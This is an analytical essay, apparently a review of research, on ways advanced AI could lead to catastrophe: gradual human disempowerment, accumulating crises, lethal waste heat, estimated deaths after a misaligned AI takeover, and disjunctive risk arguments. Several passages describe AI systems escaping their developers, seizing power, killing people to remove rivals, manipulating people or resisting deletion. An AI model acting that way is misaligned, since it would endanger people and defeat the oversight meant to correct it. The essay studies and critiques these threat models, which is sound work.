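Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent also said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

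China's official account is less specific than Bessent's claim, which he made in a spoken interview. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's position, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions.

On the day of their meeting, Trump and Xi also issued a written peace declaration with Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's main subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and the danger of nuclear war, and does not include AI among them.

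An earlier summit in September produced more written commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude, as soon as possible, a memorandum on preventing and communicating about crises. None of these commitments requires a human to approve the use of force.

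Bessent's wording is vague. He spoke of "any" military decision in one sentence and "major" operations in another, and a person who had ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation would count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Verification would be difficult even with a detailed treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a rival might never discover a small software change that could let a weapon act without approval.

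The incident channel is more modest, but it addresses a cause of war. A government that detected an attack on its command network could use the channel to ask whether the other side had ordered the attack. The answer would help only if the government believed it and received it before having to decide how to respond.

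## Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a long series of ordinary improvements in AI could permanently disempower humanity without a war or anyone seizing power. Shareholders, voters and consumers could keep their formal roles but have little real say, like an officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation.

The argument begins with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People have some direct control over these systems because they can vote and choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people believe them and pass them on. This dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, even where nobody in charge cares about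 them. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that reason, even if no AI disobeys anyone.

### Economies, states and cultures

Employers pay workers because they need their labor. An employer that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and competitors that keep their staff may lose customers. Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could take over the new tasks too. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, so companies would produce more for governments, other companies and AI systems. Managers would also let AI make decisions about hiring and investment, since waiting for a human would slow the company down.

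People might still live well while losing influence. Suppose wages fall from half of all income to a tenth while the economy grows tenfold. Total wages double, but workers' share of income falls by four-fifths, along with the influence that comes with it. In a worse case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Chin's version of the pathway also ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive, after they lose their jobs.

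Governments depend on citizens for taxes, staff and soldiers, and citizens who can withhold these can demand something in return. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI officials would need much less from its citizens. It might run hospitals and courts better than any government does now, and elections might continue, but citizens would have little to bargain with between elections. The government would also have less reason to fear an uprising if machines policed the streets.

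Oil revenue is an imperfect precedent. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic, partly because they don't have to tax their citizens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. So a government can depend much less on its citizens for money and still answer to them, although even an oil state needs people to staff its army.

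Cultural ideas and customs have always needed human followers, so those that badly harmed their followers tended to die out. For example, the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, have almost disappeared. If AI systems write, select and discuss most of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits those systems or exploits a human weakness, even if it leaves people worse off.

### Losses that reinforce one another

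When one of these systems harms people, they can often use another to correct it. Badly paid workers can vote for a higher minimum wage. Citizens with a bad government can go on strike or give money to its opponents. Campaigners can change what the public will accept, which can lead to new laws.

Each of these corrections gets weaker as people lose influence elsewhere. Workers who are no longer needed can't usefully strike, and they have less money for campaigns. The companies that replaced them can spend more on lobbying and advertising. A government that depends on taxes from those companies has a reason not to slow them down, and a country that does so anyway may fall behind its rivals. If people learn about all this mainly from AI systems run by the same companies, they may not notice that anything is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively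 irreversible without anyone having to choose it.

### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The first part is about the gap between what people want and what they can measure. For example, police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. AI can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measurement, so police departments might suppress complaints and hide their failures. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People could correct bad measurements for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand.

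Better measurements would therefore help with Christiano's problem, but they would help less with the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because an institution can know exactly what people want and still have no reason to provide it.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several versions of the Production Web story, in which automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer survive. In one version companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries either relax their rules too or lose importance.

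All three versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives each of them. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing a single AI system or company might likewise change little, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

### Small disruptions and separate harms

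In these scenarios, institutions keep working but stop serving people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead describes institutions failing. Under its accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event leads to permanent collapse.

Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

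A simple calculation shows why a slow decline could end so suddenly. Suppose that each system that fails brings down R others on average. One initial failure then leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R)

failures. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total from 5 to 10, and once R reaches 1 the sum has no limit. Society could become steadily more fragile for years with little visible effect.

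Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That connectedness is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

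*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses "polycrisis" to mean a set of harms that do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales's main explanation is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the government. Frequent cyberattacks use up money and attention. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix public problems, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

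Suppose a government can repair 10 units of damage a year. A harm that causes 8 units leaves no lasting damage, but two such harms in the same year cause 16 units and leave 6 unrepaired.

Bales discusses three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe: a small group gains extreme power, people lose control of institutions that AI runs, or AI systems take over a society too weak to stop them. He aims only to show that this is plausible. He sets aside AI's benefits and any interactions that would reduce the harm, such as an accident that leads to better regulation.

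| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative hypothesis | Polycrisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Institutions stop needing people | Repeated disruptions make society fragile | Harms worsen one another |
| State of institutions | Often effective | Close to failure | Overloaded |
| Final shock | Not needed | Needed | Possible but not needed |
| Outcome | Disempowerment | Collapse | Concentrated power, loss of control or AI takeover |

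The three accounts can imply opposite policies. Handing the power grid to an AI that repairs faults within seconds would make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes less likely, but society would then need people for one fewer task. Chin puts accumulation and disempowerment under a single heading, which hides this conflict. A polycrisis could also lead to gradual disempowerment, because an overloaded government has more reason to hand its work to AI.

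### Evidence from wages and jobs

The most direct sign of how much an economy needs people is the labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the US labour share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been 53.7 percent a quarter earlier and 63.9 percent at the start of 2000. Corporate profits rose 9 percent in the second quarter.

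According to International Business Times (December 2026), employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929. In December, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) also reported the drop below half.

Kulveit and colleagues would expect the labour share to fall, but it was already falling long before companies used language models. Quartz (2026) reported that productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, the same as its average rate since 1947. If AI were already replacing workers throughout the economy, output per hour would probably be growing faster.

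The figures are also a poor basis for a forecast. The labour share would reach zero in about 125 years if it kept falling at its average pace since 2000, but in about 15 years at its pace in the second quarter of 2026. And a falling labour share does not translate directly into lost influence, because some workers also receive profits through their pension funds.

Studies of young workers give more direct evidence about AI's effect, because they compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (*Generative AI*, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall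 in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

Together these studies suggest that AI may be making it harder to start some careers. They don't show that employers can do without people. They also measure employment rather than influence, and a society could have full employment while leaving every important decision to machines.

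### How much people delegate

Figures on delegation come closer to measuring influence. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the figure does not mean that agents did 46 percent of the company's research.

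AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The share of code written by AI can therefore overstate how much of the work people have handed over. The 88 percent figure can also overstate human influence, because it includes both changes that the programmer steering them fully understood and changes that the programmer just approved.

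Consumers have also started delegating to AI agents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its personal agent, Muse. OpenAI's rival agents can make purchases. Kulveit and colleagues expect direct controls such as consumer choice to weaken, and an agent that chooses between products takes over part of that choice. The number of accounts is weak evidence of how much choice people have handed over, because they may use their agents only to sort email.

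### What company leaders say about handing over decisions

In November 2026, a dispute between AI companies over delegating decisions to AI became public. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

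Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

None of the three executives defended a general handover of power. This is evidence of the positions they are willing to take in public, but it is weak evidence of whether a handover will happen, because gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone supporting it. Amodei's distinction is also easier to apply to one decision than to millions. For example, approving one loan is a task, but an AI that approved every loan in a country would be governing part of its economy.

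### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

People would still have shares and votes if machines did the work, so owners could still replace a company's managers and voters could still tax its profits. If the labour share fell to 10 percent of income, the government could tax all other income at about 48 percent and pay out the proceeds, which would bring the combined share of wages and payments back to 52.8 percent. Pensioners do little paid work but still have political influence because they vote.

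But pensioners live in societies that depend on workers, and those workers expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether a government would treat its citizens as well if it needed hardly any of them. The tax would also make people's income depend on the government's willingness to keep paying, and they couldn't threaten to stop working, as workers can today.

Legal ownership has a mixed record of protecting owners. Before the Industrial Revolution, English landowners held most of the country's wealth and dominated Parliament. Industry created new fortunes, many of them for other people, and the landowners gradually lost their political dominance, though many stayed rich for generations. Ownership might therefore protect people's comfort for longer than their power, and it would do little for the many people who own almost nothing.

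### Whether loyal assistants would help

An AI assistant that faithfully served its user could read a thousand-page bill, notice when an advertisement was manipulative, and find other people who share the user's complaint. This would give ordinary citizens some of the help that only companies and rich people can afford today.

The main difficulty is that loyal AI assistants may compete with one another. Suppose a company's board tells its AI chief executive to act faster than the company's rivals. The AI obeys by consulting the board less often. If other boards give the same order, they all lose oversight they would have preferred to keep, even though every AI did what its board asked.

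It is less clear why such companies would stop benefiting people, since an AI that served its shareholders would still pay them. How much competition punishes generosity depends on what people ask for. Suppose two groups of automated companies each start with capital of 100, which grows by 20 percent a year. One group spends nothing on people, so after n years it has

100 × 1.2ⁿ.

The other spends 5 a year to support people, so it has

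75 × 1.2ⁿ + 25.

The generous group always stays above three-quarters of its rival's size, because a fixed cost matters less as the companies grow. If it instead gives people 5 percent of the capital it holds at the start of each year, it grows by only 15 percent annually, and after 50 years it is about 12 percent of its rival's size.

Competition may therefore allow people to stay alive and comfortable while making it very expensive for them to keep a constant share of the economy. This makes the loss of influence more plausible than the extinction in Critch's story, which would need a further cause, such as companies seizing people's property. A possible remedy is to require the same payment from every company, so that none would fall behind its competitors by paying. Loyal assistants could help negotiate such an agreement, but it would have to cover all competing countries.

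### Whether slow change leaves time

A change that takes decades gives people time to notice it and object. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people who lose their jobs or autonomy to organize against those who profit from AI, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI.

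Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but the results are less encouraging. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won protective rules, but the studios still needed them to write. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once a strike no longer costs an employer anything.

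In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave another reason to doubt that people could always reverse course. Once AI systems do almost all the work, people have no way to run things without them, and the systems are powerful enough to stop people from trying. So the length of the transition matters less than how long people keep enough leverage to change its direction. If they notice the problem only after their work has lost its value, even a fifty-year transition could be too short.

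Differences between countries might extend that period, because a country that kept people involved could show others that doing so works. In Critch's third version, such a country falls behind instead. The outcome depends on how much growth a country gives up by keeping people involved, which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

### Observations that would separate the views

A useful test would be how quickly and cheaply organizations can take work back from AI. If they can do it within weeks and at little cost, delegation is still reversible. If it takes longer and costs more each year because the staff who knew how to do the work have left, Kulveit and colleagues' account becomes more likely. A fall in labour's share of income would also be stronger evidence for their account if it occurred mainly in the industries that use AI most and productivity there rose sharply.

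Researchers could also study what governments do for people whose work has lost its economic value. If displaced workers keep winning costly benefits through elections, votes can protect people who can't threaten to strike. If those benefits shrink even though the economy is growing and most voters want to preserve them, the legal control that people retain gives them little protection.

How societies recover from shocks would help distinguish gradual disempowerment from the accumulative hypothesis. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, blackouts and market crashes will spread further and take longer to repair. Gradual disempowerment could occur even if repairs get faster, as long as people have less and less say in how the repaired systems work. To test for a polycrisis, researchers could check whether places that have suffered one AI-related harm, such as mass unemployment,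 cope worse with the next, such as a cyberattack, than otherwise similar places do.

Researchers could test the hope that AI assistants will strengthen human agency. They could give assistants to a few residents of some towns and to all residents of others, then record how often each local council does what residents ask. If the assistants help only when few people have them, they are mostly helping their users compete with their neighbours. If councils become more responsive where everyone has an assistant, people as a group have gained influence.

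## Deaths as a side effect of indifferent or failing AI

People who had lost their influence could still live well, as long as they had food and a livable climate. But they could also die without any AI trying to kill them. A powerful AI might destroy what they need to survive while pursuing another goal, or an AI they relied on might stop working.

### How industry could make the Earth uninhabitable

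The best-known recent case for the danger of indifference is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They draw a comparison with orangutans, which most people bear no ill will, but whose forests people destroy because they want the land (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on vague theory and analogies instead of evidence. That objection matters most for the question of what an AI would want, since the physical danger is easier to check.

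Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer, so extra heat raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance as

S(1−A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

Here S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the share that the Earth reflects (0.3), Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. σ is a physical constant, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. Without waste heat, the left side comes to 238 watts per square metre and the temperature is 288 K, or 15°C. The waste heat needed to reach a higher temperature T is therefore

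Q = 238 × [(T/288)⁴ − 1].

People currently produce about 0.04 watts per square metre. The table applies the formula to three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam consider dangerous:

| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Global collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 500 | 315 | 45 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for people | 42 | 1,100 | 350 | 50 |
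| 42°C | Loss of much of the planet's water | 172 | 4,300 | 420 | 60 |

Energy use has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) report in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that AI's demand for electricity has recently grown by 15 percent a year. They calculate that, at 15 percent annual growth, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years. But they apply that rate to all human energy use from the start, and by their own figures AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's energy use grew that fast, reaching the same total would take at least 28 years longer. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect rising energy prices to slow the growth.

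The calculation assumes that the energy comes from nuclear reactions, fossil fuels or sunlight collected in space, and that it all ends up as heat on Earth. Solar panels on the ground would add at most 30 percent as much heat, because the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that hits it, but enough panels would leave no room for farms. The formula also ignores changes in clouds, ice and the atmosphere, so it probably underestimates the warming. For the continental United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36°C of warming, whereas a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

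People would have good reason to stop such growth long before it killed them, but an AI whose machines could work at 60°C would have less. It might avoid the heat by moving its industry into space, but that industry could then block the Sun. By the same formula, losing a tenth of the sunlight would cool the Earth by about 7.5°C, and a complete shell of solar collectors around the Sun would freeze it. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI might take the Earth apart for materials, because water, life and volcanoes have concentrated rare elements here that would be hard to mine from asteroids.

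### Whether an indifferent AI would spare people

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI would need some reason to leave the Earth alone. He is responding to people who expect it to do so because the solar system is so large. He accepts that the AI would give up very little, since the Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

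Trade might give an indifferent AI a reason to spare people. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the law doesn't guarantee that people's work would be worth more to the AI than the land and sunlight they use. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but for many, the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

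At first, an AI would need people to run power stations and make computer chips. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. This protection would end once machines could maintain and replace themselves.

A more promising reason for an AI to spare people is that it might care about them slightly. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a truly indifferent AI would use the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun, since it could have both. Paul Christiano replied that killing people would gain the AI only about a billionth to a trillionth of its eventual resources, and that keeping the planet habitable would probably delay its expansion by about a month. Human societies would pay more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year in total) to protect the environment or to respect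 gods that most people think don't exist. Because the AI would gain so little by killing people, even a faint preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might give an AI some concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would be the right kind of concern. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that people who love nature might still want to rid it of parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that liked having people around might similarly alter them to suit its tastes. It might also grant people's wishes without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction. These examples show that concern could go badly wrong, but they don't establish how often it would.

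Christiano's estimate of the AI's loss also assumes that the AI is patient. If an AI discounts the future by 5 percent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it expects to gain by about 0.4 percent, roughly four million times a billionth. Delay also matters more to an AI that is racing or fighting a rival, because it might lose everything by falling a few days behind. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and a complete lack of concern for humans a possible but less likely cause.

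### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and estimates how many people would die. He guesses that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that humanity would have a 25 percent chance of going extinct within 300 years.

He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks it 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, might reward them for it. He gives an 80 percent chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives

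0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

The AIs might also care more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly. Allowing for this, Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

He then adds about a 5 percent chance of extinction from the takeover itself, for example because killing people makes it easier to seize or keep power, and 4 percent from AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. That brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25 percent. In the cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

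0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent probability that AIs would care even a little. One commenter on the notes put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the product above falls from 0.68 to 0.12, and mass death becomes the likely result of a takeover. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His numbers are most useful for showing which assumption causes most of the disagreement.

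### When removing a threat becomes deliberate targeting

Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than watching them all forever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could protect itself against humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that assigning several superintelligent AI guards to every person would still take few resources.

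An AI that kills people to prevent a rival counts as deliberately targeting humanity, while one that overheats the planet by running its factories does not. The same AI could easily move from one category to the other. In one of Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios, an AI ignores humanity while it builds a shell around the Sun, then sterilizes the Earth in response when people try to destroy the shell with space weapons.

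Greenblatt's figures all assume that AIs have seized power from humanity, which already counts as deliberate targeting, even if the deaths come later from indifference. Indifference is a separate pathway only if the AI gained its power in some other way, for example because people gradually handed it control of the economy. Adding Greenblatt's 15 percent to an estimate for hostile takeover therefore counts some of the same catastrophes twice.

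### How an AI in charge could fail

An AI that cared about people could still harm them by breaking down if they depended on it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several ways a singleton could break down, some with closer parallels in existing computers than others.

Hardware errors are common in ordinary computers, but a singleton or a locked-in regime could correct them by comparing several copies of its goal. The errors would be more dangerous if everything depended on one central computer.

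Faulty self-modification is a more serious concern, because a singleton would have to change its own code repeatedly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers around the world. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed. The company's automatic checks had missed the mistake. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines. Many crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Nearly all the machines were working again within ten days.

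Conflict between parts of a system also has a real-world parallel. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to much of the internet, had an outage that it traced to two copies of a program that maintained the internet addresses of a database service. One copy ran late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the service with no addresses. The automatic system couldn't repair the damage, so engineers restored the addresses. This took less than three hours, but other services that depended on the database took most of the day to recover.

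Turchin and Denkenberger imagine more dramatic conflicts. An AI might create a successor to test it, and the successor might then resist being deleted. Robots on distant space missions might rebel because orders take so long to reach them. Their historical example is Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules, which they say failed when one rule began copying itself. The Amazon outage suggests that parts of a system can disable it without having ambitions of their own, since each copy of the program was doing its assigned job.

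The least supported idea is that an AI might conclude that its goal is empty. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might realize that it can't derive any goal from facts about the world, decide that its goals are arbitrary, and halt. But this reasoning doesn't justify halting any more than carrying on, so the AI would stop only if it already had a rule against pursuing goals it couldn't justify. A contradictory goal is a more plausible cause of halting, because conflicting instructions can already make ordinary software freeze.

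Turchin and Denkenberger also cite Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem and conclude that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. Turing proved the narrower claim that no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Engineers can still prove that particular programs will keep running. Turing's proof doesn't rule out doing the same for a huge AI that kept rewriting itself, though it would be much harder.

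### What would make an outage unrecoverable

The CrowdStrike and Amazon failures ended because people outside the broken systems knew how to repair them and had food, electricity and transport while they worked. An outage could become a collapse if those conditions no longer held.

The failure would first have to affect almost everything at once. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) worries that AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw exposes every system of the same type. If one AI ran every power grid, or many grids used copies of the same AI, a fault in one grid would probably exist in all of them. A mixture of different systems would be safer from shared faults. Turchin and Denkenberger note that a less centralized AI would resist bugs better but be more prone to war between its parts.

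The outage would also have to outlast people's supplies. Suppose a region has enough food for 60 days, and that people can keep up a share m of the normal supply without the AI. If they eat as usual, the food lasts

60/(1−m) days.

If people can produce half of the normal supply themselves, they have 120 days to repair the system. If they can produce only a tenth, they have about 67 days. A 90-day repair would be finished in time in the first case, but too late to prevent a famine in the second. Rationing would help, but dependence can be dangerous even when failures are no more frequent than before. As an AI takes over more farming and transport, the share that people can produce themselves (m) falls, and so does the time available for repairs.

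Repairs might require the system that had failed. Electricity grids already face a version of this problem because most power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators keep some generators that can start without it. A society run by AI would need similar reserves, including people who could operate water systems, farms and factories by hand. If no human understood the AI's code, nobody might be able to restart it. Machines that kept running could make matters worse. Turchin and Denkenberger mention military drones that might start wars without central supervision.

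Even a failure this large would not necessarily end civilization permanently. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider what would happen if nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere destroyed all unshielded electronics. Fuel extraction, electricity and industry would stop, and huge numbers of people could starve unless society had prepared. They think technological civilization would probably recover, but allow that the chaos could lead to extinction. For the collapse to be permanent, something would have to keep survivors from rebuilding for generations, such as dangerous machines that kept running or an environment the AI had altered so that people could live in it only with the AI's constant help.

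## Adding up the probabilities of separate pathways

Someone who thinks that permanent rule, AI war and the other pathways are each unlikely might still worry about the total risk, which is the probability that at least one of them leads to catastrophe. The total risk depends on how likely each pathway is and how the pathways are related.

### Conditional probability, independence and mutual exclusion

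Imagine 100 equally likely futures. A catastrophic AI war happens in 5 of them, one power rules permanently in 3, and both happen in 2. The probability of permanent rule is 3 percent, but among the five futures with a war it is 2 in 5, or 40 percent. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another happens:

P(rule | war) = P(rule and war) / P(war) = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

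Two events are independent if learning that one happens does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. War and permanent rule are not independent here, because a war makes permanent rule much more likely.

Two events are mutually exclusive if they can't both happen. This differs from independence, which means that one event happening doesn't change the probability of the other. If war and permanent rule were mutually exclusive, a war would reduce the probability of permanent rule to zero.

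With more than two events, multiplying the probabilities can give the wrong answer even if each pair is independent. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and there are three possible events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these are independent. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives a 1 in 8 chance that none of them happens. But at least one always happens, because if neither coin lands heads, the coins match.

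### The arguments of Sotala and Soares

Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that each stage of the standard AI risk story could happen in several ways, so blocking one way is not enough. He was replying to the common objection that this story needs a long series of events, in which an AI escapes from its developers, becomes powerful enough to take over the world, and does so before anyone notices. At the second stage, for example, an AI might gain a decisive advantage because a new algorithm suddenly makes use of plentiful spare hardware, because machines design ever faster machines, or because they design ever smarter ones. People might also hand over more and more work to AI. Several of these could happen together.

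Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) extends the argument to the other steps in a catastrophe scenario. An AI might not need superintelligence if it was good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. It might not need to escape either. In a summary of the work, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala suggests that developers might release an AI to keep up with competitors, for ethical reasons, or because they trusted it. An AI that officially only gave advice could also be in control in practice if it had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

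In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe, so the total risk is at least the probability of the most likely condition. A conjunctive model requires several conditions to hold together, so the risk is no higher than the probability of the least likely one. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that real disasters can mix the two. Sotala's account does, because an AI needs both a dangerous ability and the freedom to use it, but there are several routes to each. These routes make the standard story less dependent on any single one than critics suppose, but they don't establish that the risk is high.

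Nate Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) makes the stronger claim that AGI is more than 90 percent likely to ruin humanity's future within our lifetimes. Soares lists things that must all go right to avoid ruin, whereas Sotala lists ways to fail. The world has to allow some safe way of using AGI, and a leading organization has to have time to carry it out. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organization has to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones and keep its technology from leaking.

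Soares doesn't give a probability for each requirement. As an illustration, if there were three independent requirements, each with a 50 percent chance of being met, the probability of success would be 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. But a world competent enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others. If the three were either all met or all missed, the probability of success would be 50 percent.

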